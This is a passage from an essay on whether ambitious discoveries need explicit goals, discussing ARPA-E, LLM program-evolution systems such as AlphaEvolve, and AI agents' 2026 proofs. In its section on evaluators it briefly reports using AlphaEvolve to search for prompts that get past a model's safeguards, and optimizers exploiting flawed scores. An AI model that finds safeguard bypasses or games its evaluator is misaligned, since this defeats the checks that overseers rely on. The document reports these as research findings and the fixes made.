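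Comparisons with rejected applicants are useful but tend to overstate ARPA-E's effect. The agency's staff were trying to pick the best proposals, and if they succeeded, the winners would have done better even without the money. Investors may also treat an award as a sign of quality. More importantly for the argument about objectives, the rejected startups were also trying to build energy technologies, with less money. The comparison therefore tests the effect of ARPA-E's funding and management, and provides almost no evidence about the effect of having a goal.

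Comparing ARPA-E with the NIH doesn't settle the matter either. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2018) reports an average of 0.52 patents and 2.42 publications per ARPA-E project. Li and colleagues counted 17,093 direct patents from 365,380 NIH grants, which works out to about 0.05 per grant, less than a tenth of the ARPA-E rate. But energy startups need patents to protect their products, while university biologists mainly produce papers. The ARPA-E average also leaves out patents by other firms that build on ARPA-E research, and NIH grants contributed most through patents of that kind.

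### Both groups had goals

The clearest measured advantage of freedom is that scientists produce more highly cited papers, but the scientists in that study also received time, money and security. Patents show no such advantage. NIH grants for scientists' own ideas and for targeted calls contributed to patents at similar rates, and startups in ARPA-E's directed programme patented more than comparable firms. This difference makes sense because scientists cite work they find interesting, including work that opens a new topic, whereas patents favour work that somebody can turn into a product.

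The funding programs in these studies differ in who chooses the goal, how specific it has to be, how soon the funder expects results and what happens if the scientist changes course. None of the studies compares having a goal with having none. A Howard Hughes investigator still tries to answer particular questions, but can switch to others without asking permission. An NIH applicant has to state aims in the application, even for an original idea.

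A funder could separate some of these by giving applicants near the cut-off the same money for the same number of years, and drawing lots to decide who must stick to the proposed project and who may work on anything. To compare the groups fairly, the funder would have to count useful results in any field as well as progress on the original proposals. Most scientists in the free group would probably start with the project they had proposed, so the experiment would mainly test whether it helps to let people abandon a goal when they find something better.

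## Language models that search for programs against an automatic score

Researchers can read, change or remove the aim of a search program because it is written in code, whereas a funder can't control what a scientist is really aiming for. Since 2023, several groups have built search programs in which a large language model proposes candidates and a program called an evaluator scores them automatically. Lehman and Stanley's programs altered candidates at random. A model trained on huge amounts of human writing and code may propose a useful step that random changes would almost never produce, so these systems test Lehman and Stanley's argument in a new way.

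### The loop in AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is probably the best known of these systems. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the user supplies an evaluator and a starting program, which can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats six steps:

1. Pick a parent program from the database, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. Put these programs and their scores into a prompt that asks for an improvement.
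3. Have a language model write a change, usually as a block of old code and the new code that should replace it.
4. Apply the change to the parent to make a child program.
5. Run the child through the evaluator, which returns one or more scores.
6. Store promising children in the database with their scores.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, give the example of connecting 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a four-sided loop. An ordinary hill-climbing search would add or remove one line at a time. AlphaEvolve instead changes a program that draws the network, and the evaluator runs the program, checks the network against the rules and counts its lines. The best network is highly regular, so a short program can describe it. Most of the irregular networks where hill climbing gets stuck probably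 have no short description, so a search through programs may never visit them.

AlphaEvolve's forerunner, FunSearch, worked in much the same way but evolved only a single function of up to 20 lines. It used millions of samples from small language models, and larger models did not improve its results. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to several hundred lines, needs only thousands of samples and does better with stronger models.

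Both systems preserve variety as well as high scores. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) describes how FunSearch divides its programs into islands, which are populations that evolve independently. It periodically clears out the worst islands and restarts them with programs from the survivors. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve uses islands or a MAP-Elites grid to balance scores against variety in features such as a program's length and complexity.

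### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues first tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49, and nobody had improved on that for complex matrices in 56 years.

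Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, then assembled 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. For example, it raised the record for the number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions without overlapping from 592 to 593.

For most of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that *search for* a solution. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, and its score was the quality of the solution it found. One slow request to a language model could therefore produce a program that quickly searched through millions of candidates.

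On one problem, AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the record without help. The problem asks for a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} works for *n* = 6. Mathematicians rate a set by its size squared divided by *n*, and lower is better. This set scores 16/6, or about 2.667. The record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers that works for *n* = 6,166. AlphaEvolve reached 2.6390 after the researchers showed it code for Singer difference sets, a known family of sets.

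Another problem is to overlap *n* thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible. AlphaEvolve quickly beat a published construction by Keich for particular values of *n*. When the researchers asked for a single readable method that works for every *n*, its proposals did worse than Keich's for large *n*. AlphaEvolve became competitive only after the researchers suggested Keich's construction as a starting point.

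In a third case, a very small hint improved the result. A Nikodym set is a set of points such that every point in the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and mathematicians want the smallest one. In a finite plane of *q*² points, where *q* is the square of a prime, a known construction leaves out about *q*^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about *q* log *q*. If *q* is 10,201, that is roughly 94,000 points instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. The researchers then told it that leaving out about *q*^(3/2) points was possible, without saying how. It immediately found sets that left out on the order of *q*^(3/2) points, and eventually matched the known construction.

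### What would separate the two claims?

AlphaEvolve pursues a fixed score and has beaten results that had stood for decades, which counts against the strong claim. A defender of the claim could reply that these goals weren't ambitious in Stanley and Lehman's sense. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at constructions already within reach of current mathematics and is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight. As with the Moon landing, though, it is easier to say a goal was within reach after someone has achieved it, and few people in 2020 would have said that about beating Strassen's record.

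People often did some exploring before they settled on a score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but they also had to choose scores carefully. When they searched for cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of touching pairs, because it also rewarded near misses. The score stayed fixed during a run, but people could change it between runs.

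The weak claim, that varied stepping stones matter, instead predicts that a system that keeps them should beat one that keeps only its best programs, given the same model, evaluator and budget. The archives in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve fit this claim but don't test it, since a designer can include an archive that turns out to help very little.

### Small improvements and novelty

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same simple loop with 15 language models on eight tasks, such as planning a short route through 60 cities and writing a rule for packing items into bins. Each model attempted each task twice, with 30 generations of ten candidates per attempt, for a total of 72,000 candidates. They defined a candidate's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier candidate.

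The best predictor of a run's final result was how often it improved on its best score so far, which explained roughly twice as much of the variation as the model's ability to solve the task without search. Successful models mostly made small changes to good candidates and gradually concentrated on one region, while weaker models repeatedly moved to distant candidates without developing any of them. Average novelty did not predict the final result, but novelty did raise the chance of an improvement when a generation's candidates were already close together.

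This counts less against the weak claim than it first appears to. The best predictor, how often a run improved, partly restates the result, because a run that improves often will tend to finish with a high score almost by definition. Zhang and colleagues also compared models that happened to produce more or less novelty, without ever rewarding novelty itself. Most importantly, their program chose parents from the top fifth of the population and discarded the lowest scorers whenever the pool was full, so an unusual candidate with a poor score could rarely become a stepping stone, however promising it was. The models were also old by late 2026 standards, and the strongest included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

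Evidence on mixing models is similarly divided. Georgiev and colleagues noticed that runs using only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one, perhaps because the cheaper model produced different approaches. Zhang and colleagues replaced some of a strong model's proposals with those of a model they had chosen because it was worse at making improvements, and performance fell steeply on the route-planning and bin-packing tasks. Because of that choice, the result shows the harm from weak refinement more clearly than it shows the value of variety.

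### Ten records with a single champion

Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, used no archive. The task was to fit a given number of circles, of any sizes, into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Sander's program kept one champion solver. In each round, Claude Fable 5.1, a language model, received the champion, the scores and the last 12 ideas, and wrote a complete replacement. The program kept the replacement only if its total score was higher. An overnight run costing $27.72 beat the records for ten different numbers of circles by 2.4 to 5.4 percent.

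The starting solver had already beaten all ten records before the language model changed anything, so the result is not strong evidence that a search can do without varied stepping stones. Over the whole run, the total for the 12 sizes tested rose from 59.39 to 59.98, about 1 percent. Nearly all of that gain came in the first five rounds, which cost $4.96. The remaining rounds cost $22.76 and added 0.02.

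The old records were also weak. The record for 102 circles was only 5.055, while the record for 101 was 5.164, so adding a tiny circle in a gap in the 101-circle packing would have beaten the 102-circle record. On the two smallest sizes, 26 and 32 circles, Sander's program came very close to the records without beating them. The run shows that one champion is enough to make quick progress on an easy target, but not whether an archive would have found anything better after round five, because the solver may already have been close to the best possible packings.

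### Many candidates, one idea

In *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (October 2026), Ran, Jia and colleagues report a problem that looks much more like deception. They distinguish a candidate from the principle behind it. For a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip, one principle is to split the data into blocks, process them in parallel and merge the results. Dozens of kernels can follow this principle with different block sizes. A search may therefore keep producing new candidates after it has stopped trying new principles.

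To measure this, the researchers sorted a run's best candidates by principle and calculated an effective number of principles:

*N* = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where *p* is the share of candidates that follow each principle. If 50 candidates divide equally between two principles, *N* is 2. If 49 follow one and a single candidate follows the other, *N* is only about 1.1.

A search that uses few principles may be stuck, or it may have settled on the best one. Ran and colleagues therefore looked for three signs together: few effective principles, a long plateau with much of the budget unused, and a result well short of what other people or programs had already achieved. They examined 161 runs on designing molecules, choosing representative points in a network and writing GPU kernels. They found at least some evidence of a harmful collapse in 78.3 percent of the runs, and all the main signs in 55.3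 percent.

The kernel runs show how a search gets into this state. Of 80 runs with the four main language models, 64 ended with at most two effective principles and a kernel that took at least twice as long to run as an expert's. In 48 of those, progress had also stalled with at least 30 percent of the budget left. The expert's approach almost always first appeared in a kernel that was slower than the current best. The search usually made only a handful of further attempts at approaches that started out slower, compared with dozens at those that started out faster.

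Suppose the current kernel takes 10 milliseconds. The first version of a different approach takes 14, but 20 rounds of tuning would bring it down to 4. A search program that builds on its fastest kernels will probably never do that tuning. The slow first version is a stepping stone, and speed is a deceptive objective at that point in the search. Ran and colleagues connect this to novelty search, but caution that they observed a pattern and did not prove that a slow start causes an approach to be neglected.

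Two comparison tasks show that narrowing can be harmless. On a small network, where the researchers could check every possible choice, the searches came close to the best one. On a simpler kernel, 24 of 25 runs ended with at most two principles, but every run produced a kernel more than twice as fast as the expert's.

### Why more variety didn't fix it

Ran and colleagues then tried to broaden the search for molecules. They made the model's output more random, asked for proposals unrelated to earlier molecules, added web searches, and used two language models together. Of the 65 runs with such changes, 73.8 percent still gave some support for collapse, compared with 90 percent of the 40 runs in the main molecular comparison. The changes may have helped a little, but the two groups of runs used different mixtures of methods. Average best scores rose from 4.028 to between 4.05 and 4.29, while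 the best known molecule scores 4.699.

Generating more varied candidates does little good if selection then removes the variety. A MAP-Elites grid can preserve variety, but only in the features that define the grid. A grid based on program length and complexity could easily put a slow kernel with a promising new approach in the same cell as a fast kernel with the old approach, and would then discard the slow kernel. Choosing a behaviour characterisation is harder here than in robotics because the principle behind a program is more difficult to measure than a robot's position.

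One of the tested systems, PiEvo, keeps an explicit list of principles but still got stuck on one strategy. Its best molecules seemed varied, with about 31 effective scaffolds, or underlying structures, but in one run 90.4 percent of the last 1,000 attempts built molecules around large rings. PiEvo revises its principles when results are unexpected, so a poor strategy that performs as badly as expected doesn't lead to a revision.

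A search can also retreat. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PACEvolve*, found that a history full of failed attempts leads language models to propose more ideas of the same sort. Their program, PACEvolve, measures how much of the remaining distance to a target score each improvement closes:

progress = (old error − new error) / (old error − target error)

If the target error is 0, reducing the error from 10 to 8 counts as progress of 0.2, and so does reducing it from 1 to 0.8. When the running average of progress falls too low, the search may return to an earlier state, usually one near the start, and drop everything since then from the model's prompt. Together with a better-organised memory and exchanges between parallel searches, this backtracking beat earlier systems at finding equations, writing GPU kernels and speeding up the training of a language model. The score still guides the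 search, but a lack of progress now triggers a change of direction, as it does for people working on the nine-dot problem.

Another remedy is to let a new idea mature before it is officially evaluated. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a language model can run up to ten private experiments on a program before submitting it. On two scheduling and packing tasks, with three models, this produced better programs on average than an otherwise identical version without experiments. It also needed far fewer official evaluations to match that version's final results. This fits the argument that a planner pursuing a goal will seek information. Private experiments might also rescue an approach whose first version is slow, though Peng and colleagues did not test that directly.

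Running one of these systems with and without its varied archive, and changing nothing else, would test the weak claim directly. Zhang and colleagues kept only top scorers in their pool, Sander kept one champion, and Peng and colleagues gave every version the same kind of grid, so none of them made that comparison. Ran and colleagues provide good evidence that deceptive objectives still trap searches that use language models, but much weaker evidence about how those searches could escape.

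### What changes during a search

The final score isn't enough to tell whether a system found a new idea or merely adjusted an old one. To investigate this, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined the complete records of 121 runs of four systems on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming. The systems included OpenEvolve, an open-source program that is modelled on AlphaEvolve and uses a MAP-Elites grid, and ShinkaEvolve, which rejects proposed programs that are too similar to earlier ones.

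The most common edit was adjusting a numerical setting. The edits most likely to raise the score were rarer, such as using an outside software library, making the code more efficient or reorganising the program. About 30 percent of the lines that models added exactly matched lines the search had deleted earlier. This happened in nearly every run, so a varied grid or a novelty filter doesn't seem to prevent it. Restoring an old line isn't always a mistake, but at that rate much of the search must be retrying code it had already tried.

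Successful programs also had short ancestries. Every run lasted 100 rounds, but the best program was typically only six steps from the starting program in mathematics and four in competitive programming. Most of the search effort went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program. The Picbreeder skull had 74 generations of ancestors, though the numbers aren't directly comparable because a step written by a language model can change far more than a random mutation. Still, the runs showed little sign of long chains of stepping stones.

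The records are weak evidence about the value of ShinkaEvolve's novelty filter, because the four systems differ in many other ways. A comparison by Yan and colleagues has the same limitation. In it, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve each made ten attempts to recover an equation from data, and their average errors were nearly identical.

### Evaluators that reward the wrong thing

An objective can also mislead a search by being too easy to satisfy. When Georgiev and colleagues began using AlphaEvolve, they asked it for a mathematical function and estimated the function's score by sampling. The search always ended up with a very irregular function that got an impossibly high score because of sampling errors. Unlike the maze robots, this search didn't get stuck, and its score kept rising even though the solution was worthless.

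These mistakes are harder to spot when the score is only slightly wrong. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible probe.

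The gains on test data were smaller than the gains in score during the search. Training a probe involves some chance, and the researchers believe an early jump in the score came partly from selecting lucky runs. Averaging several training runs for each design reduced the problem. The final AlphaEvolve design had a weighted test error of 2.53 percent, down from 3.53 percent for the starting design. A probe the researchers had designed by hand had an error of 2.64 percent, which was not significantly different from the final AlphaEvolve design's error.

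Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to look for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. In early runs it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the evaluator counted the missing reply as a success. They changed the rule so that a missing reply counted as a failure. They recommend starting with small runs, tracking measures that the search isn't optimising, and fixing the evaluator before running a larger search.

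The competitive programming runs show the same gap between the score and the real aim. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had improved on a contest's public tests and scored them on its private ones. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 percent of the problems checked, so those gains didn't carry over. On one problem where both programs had improved on the public tests, OpenEvolve's gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610.

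Ignoring the score would not solve this, because somebody still has to decide which candidates are worth using. Asking for novelty creates other problems. One of Kramár and colleagues' prompts asked for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of, and late in the search the best programs contained baffling comments about "Holographic Attention". A varied archive might help by preserving legitimate solutions that score lower than a cheat, but only if someone notices the cheat and goes back for them.

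### Does the model already have the stepping stones?

A language model's training text describes many of the stepping stones that older searches would have had to find by wandering. In Sander's fourth round, the model suggested starting from a hexagonal arrangement of circles, an idea that experts would recognise. AlphaEvolve also uses thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions, and it does better with stronger models, which suggests that the model's knowledge replaces some of the search. But the drop in samples exaggerates the reduction in search, because many of AlphaEvolve's programs each search through millions of candidates themselves.

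Smith ran a more direct test. Smith had first built a system that made a language model follow the scientific method, with a hypothesis, a prediction and an experiment in every round. The system wrote a program for finding patterns in DNA that beat the standard tool. When progress stalled, a second agent challenged one of the first agent's assumptions and drew ideas from an unrelated field such as architecture. For the test, Smith registered a plan in advance and compared ten versions of the system's loop with asking the same model for a complete program many times and picking the best.

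Seven of the ten versions failed to beat these independent attempts. The full system did worse than they did and cost seven to eight times as much, and the agent that supplied unfamiliar perspectives made no useful difference to the score. The best version was a bare loop that showed the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt. Smith concludes that the agents were sampling what the model had already learned in training. The study is by one person and rests mainly on one task, for which models can draw on many published methods. It therefore can't establish whether the conclusion holds for less familiar problems.

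In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a limit to what the model could contribute from its own knowledge. They ran an open-source version of AlphaEvolve for 100 rounds on a task of predicting molecular properties. The score rose from 0.791 to 0.797, and the best program was a direct child of the starting one. When they added a step that searched the scientific literature for ideas, the score reached 0.815. The task is a public benchmark, so the literature may have contained methods already known to work on it. Even so, the model had not produced the missing stepping stones by itself, although they had already been published.

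A search also may not make good use of an idea it is given. Ran and colleagues gave their searches for molecules a hint describing the principle behind the best molecules known. With DeepSeek's model, the average best score rose from 3.998 to 4.699, matching the record, but GPT-5.4 and Qwen did not improve. On GPU kernels, naming the expert's approach from the start improved 14 of 46 runs and made 21 worse, while a general warning to try something fundamentally different improved 28 of 48 and made 12 worse.

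So a model's knowledge seems to replace much of the undirected search when the useful steps are familiar and their first versions score well. It helps less when the first versions of a good idea score badly, and there is little reason to expect it to supply an idea that nobody has written down. Georgiev and colleagues describe how one such idea emerged when AlphaEvolve searched for small Nikodym sets in three dimensions. It built a promising set from surfaces so complicated that another AI system had trouble analysing them. The mathematicians replaced them with simpler surfaces, added a probabilistic argument, and got a better construction than any known before. AlphaEvolve's result became a stepping stone because people looked at how it worked as well as at its score.

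## AI agents on famous open problems and on undirected searches in 2026

Several results from the autumn of 2026 address problems that mathematicians had named and recorded as difficult decades earlier. Their goals are therefore harder to dismiss as unambitious than AlphaEvolve's. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute listed seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each.

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

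The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft. The prize question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which is called a blowup. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that blowup can happen, even if the outside force acting on the fluid is smooth.

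OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search, which began on September 1 after OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They set agents using a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, in groups whose members could message one another. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. A proof of A or B would mean that the fluid stays smooth, while a proof of C or D would mean that it can blow up under a smooth force. The researchers gave A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so the groups worked towards opposite answers.

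The researchers also assigned some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth a flow. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that blowup can occur there with no outside force, which surprised them. The researchers then moved agents off the other Millennium problems, showed them the Euler proof and encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them.

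A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

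The agents had a stated goal throughout, but the researchers kept several goals open and moved resources when one of them unexpectedly looked reachable. Sharing ideas between separate groups also resembles the islands in FunSearch. All this fits the weak claim but doesn't test it, because nobody ran 10,000 agents on a single approach for comparison. The Euler problem was a stepping stone that closely resembled the goal, and OpenAI had included it as an easier problem of the same kind.

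### An unpopular method

Another stepping stone was a published method by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI relied heavily on it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. So did two rivals, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used AI to prove blowup for the Euler equations and two related equations under a smooth force.

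Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the method by writing the equation as *N*(*u*) = *f*, where *u* is the flow and *f* is the outside force. Start with a flow that has no fine detail, *u*₁, and the force it needs, *f*₁. Then add a finely detailed correction, *u*₂, that emerges shortly before the intended blowup:

*N*(*u*₁ + *u*₂) = *f*₁ + *f*₂

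The trick is to choose a correction that is fairly large but needs very little extra force, then repeat this with finer and finer detail. As a rough picture, suppose each round adds 1 to the top speed but needs only half as much extra force as the round before. The top speed then grows without limit, while the total extra force never exceeds twice the first round's.

A smooth force also has to vary gently from place to place. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but adding up infinitely many corrections left the force rough. The AI-assisted teams found ways to make it smooth.

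Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were also looking for blowups, so this stepping stone came from people with much the same goal but an unusual approach. Since 2013, most specialists had used computers to simulate a likely blowup and then proved that the errors were too small to matter. Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation used no computers, so a funder who supported only the dominant approach would have missed it. This is a good argument for backing varied approaches to a goal, but not for dropping the goal.

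The more familiar approach also worked in November, when Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove blowup for Navier–Stokes without any outside force. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they followed one of the expected paths by building an approximate solution numerically and then converting it into an exact one.

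### The dispute over unpublished work

Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their September results 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own. They published early because word of their progress had leaked. They had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, and Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI's proof also used a smooth outside force. Hardly anyone else he knew of was taking that route, and he doubted that a model given only the problem statement would find it within days. But he said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data.

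OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It says de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out. It also recognises that the pair came first on the Euler equations with an outside force. The agents and the pair may have taken the same route independently, since versions C and D of the official problem allow a smooth force and OpenAI says it assigned both versions. That doesn't explain how the agents chose their method, though they had access to a published method through a stored copy of the internet.

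The rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes may also have helped. It was false, but it prompted OpenAI to try the problem. AlphaEvolve found much better Nikodym sets after researchers told it only that such sets existed, and news that someone has solved a famous problem is a similar hint.

The dispute bears on who deserves credit and whether researchers can safely use these tools on unpublished ideas. It matters less for the strong claim, because Buckmaster and Alpöge were also deliberately working towards blowup.

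### An old trick for a problem from 1979

For a matrix with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* matrix, but nobody has found one for the permanent. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. The conjecture is known as VP ≠ VNP and is an algebraic relative of the more famous P ≠ NP.

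Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs on November 23, 2026. Ignoring constants, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least

2^((log *n*)^(4/3)) = *n*^((log *n*)^(1/3))

operations. With logarithms to base 2, the exponent on the right is 3 when *n* is 2²⁷, or about 134 million, and 10 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. It grows very slowly but eventually passes any fixed number. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

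The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's first impression, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), is that the two proofs use similar techniques. Both end with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". It constructs an object that differs from the first item on a list in one place, from the second in another, and so on, so it can't be on the list. Georg Cantor used it in the nineteenth century to compare infinite sets. In the Computational Complexity blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow adds that Anthropic's proof first splits the problem into two cases with a variant of the asymptotic spectrum, a tool Volker Strassen developed to study matrix multiplication.

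Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni designed to attack P versus NP, with the permanent and determinant as its first target. Stanley and Lehman could fairly cite this as an example, since the tools built for the problem went unused while a trick Cantor invented for another purpose helped to solve it. But the final step was directed. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's result and wrote both the paper and the computer-checked proof. If the two companies' proofs are as similar as they look, most of the ingredients were probably already available to any strong model that aimed at the problem.

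### Progress that may not lead to the goal

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the "nontrivial" zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. In summer 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt a proof. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2 percent of these zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of at least 41.6 percent. The ambitious goal led to a useful by-product, as Pfizer's search for an angina drug led to Viagra.

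The fraction could be a deceptive measure of closeness to the goal, because even a proof that it is 100 percent would allow rare exceptions among infinitely many zeros. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) says the company didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove a generalised version in November. Tao reports that, on very early analysis, the proof seems to draw on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of deep connections between different areas of mathematics. If that holds up, working only on raising the percentage might never have led to the proof, while someone aiming at the hypothesis itself could still switch approaches.

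### Searches with looser aims

When a search has no stated goal, someone has to decide afterwards which results are worth having. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes letting Claude look for problems that suited its abilities, which led him to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields, but at first many of the connections were correct but not scientifically interesting. Schwartz then worked with specialists to steer the toolkit towards questions that researchers in their fields cared about.

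A find from a broad search supports searching without a target only if nobody steered the search towards it. Suppose AI agents searching DNA databases find an unfamiliar enzyme system. The find is modest evidence for broad searches if researchers hadn't told the agents what sort of system to look for and specialists consider the system worth studying.

AutoDiscovery automates part of deciding what is worth pursuing by choosing hypotheses according to how much they would surprise a language model. If a model thinks one hypothesis is 10 percent likely and another is 90 percent likely, data that raised both to 95 percent would make the first much more surprising. This rule avoids rediscovering what the model already believes, but mistakes in the data and facts that every specialist knows can also be surprising. The AI Scientist, which has an open-ended research mode, produced a workshop paper.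 Reviewers can judge whether such a paper is sound and interesting, but it takes longer to find out whether other researchers can build on it.

### When solving the problem is only a proxy

Tao argues that solving problems such as Navier–Stokes is "only a proxy goal" for developing mathematical understanding. On this view, a famous problem can itself be a misleading objective. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. People who struggle with a hard problem often invent methods that are useful elsewhere, and an unreadable proof may provide fewer of them.

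Buckmaster called one of his own September papers "AI slop", and the November proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis was an enormous piece of code for Lean, a proof-checking program. Both could still lead to further discoveries. Mathematicians began trying to extract the strategy from the Lean proof, and Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu produced a readable proof of blowup for Euler without an outside force. The number of new stepping stones the AI proofs provide will depend partly on how much of this work people do.

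### How often did aiming fail?

OpenAI's release of 722 papers on October 6 gives a rare indication of how often directed searches fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and organised the results into 372 groups. If each group represents one problem, the model solved about 9 percent of them, which is consistent with the figure of under 10 percent in Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so most of the successful searches did not need the elaborate organisation that OpenAI used for Navier–Stokes.

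Nobody has published a comparable rate for undirected searches, and one would be hard to calculate because a search with no target always finds something and its owners choose which findings to announce. Companies also have reasons to publicise their successes at both kinds of search. The mathematical cases have a further bias, because agents can check a proof with Lean but can't check a cancer treatment that way.

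Even with these biases, the cases refute the strong claim if it means that people and systems reach ambitious discoveries *only* when they aren't aiming at them. These goals were ambitious by the standards of people who did not yet know the outcome. On November 24, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with matrix size, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected a proof of any value above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

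These cases can't show whether *most* ambitious discoveries come from people with other aims. The literature may have brought each problem within one step of a solution, as a defender of that claim could say, but experts evidently couldn't tell beforehand, so advice to stop aiming until one step away would have been useless. The earlier steps don't all support the claim either. Although Cantor had no interest in arithmetic circuits, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa spent years looking for blowups in fluids.

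## What a subquestion tree leaves out when every question must serve the goal

Anyone working on Valiant's conjecture could use diagonalization because Cantor had already discovered it. If he hadn't, someone breaking the conjecture into subquestions would have needed to ask a question that led to it, and comparing the sizes of infinite sets doesn't look like a step towards counting multiplications.

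### How questions get into a tree

A subquestion tree limits what each answer contains, as well as which questions get asked. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives the example of estimating how many cells there are in a frog of a certain species. Someone can split this into two subquestions, the volume of the frog and the volume of one of its cells, and divide the first answer by the second. Whoever works out the volume of a cell returns only that number, not anything else they noticed about frogs.

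Some AI systems enforce the rule that every question must serve the goal. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026), a language model can hand a subtask to a fresh copy of itself. The copy passes back its answer and the program discards its working, which limits how much text any copy has to read. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a system with an explicit relevance filter. One agent plans lemmas (intermediate results) and must name every goal that a new lemma is meant to serve. An agent proving any other goal can't use that lemma, even if it would help.

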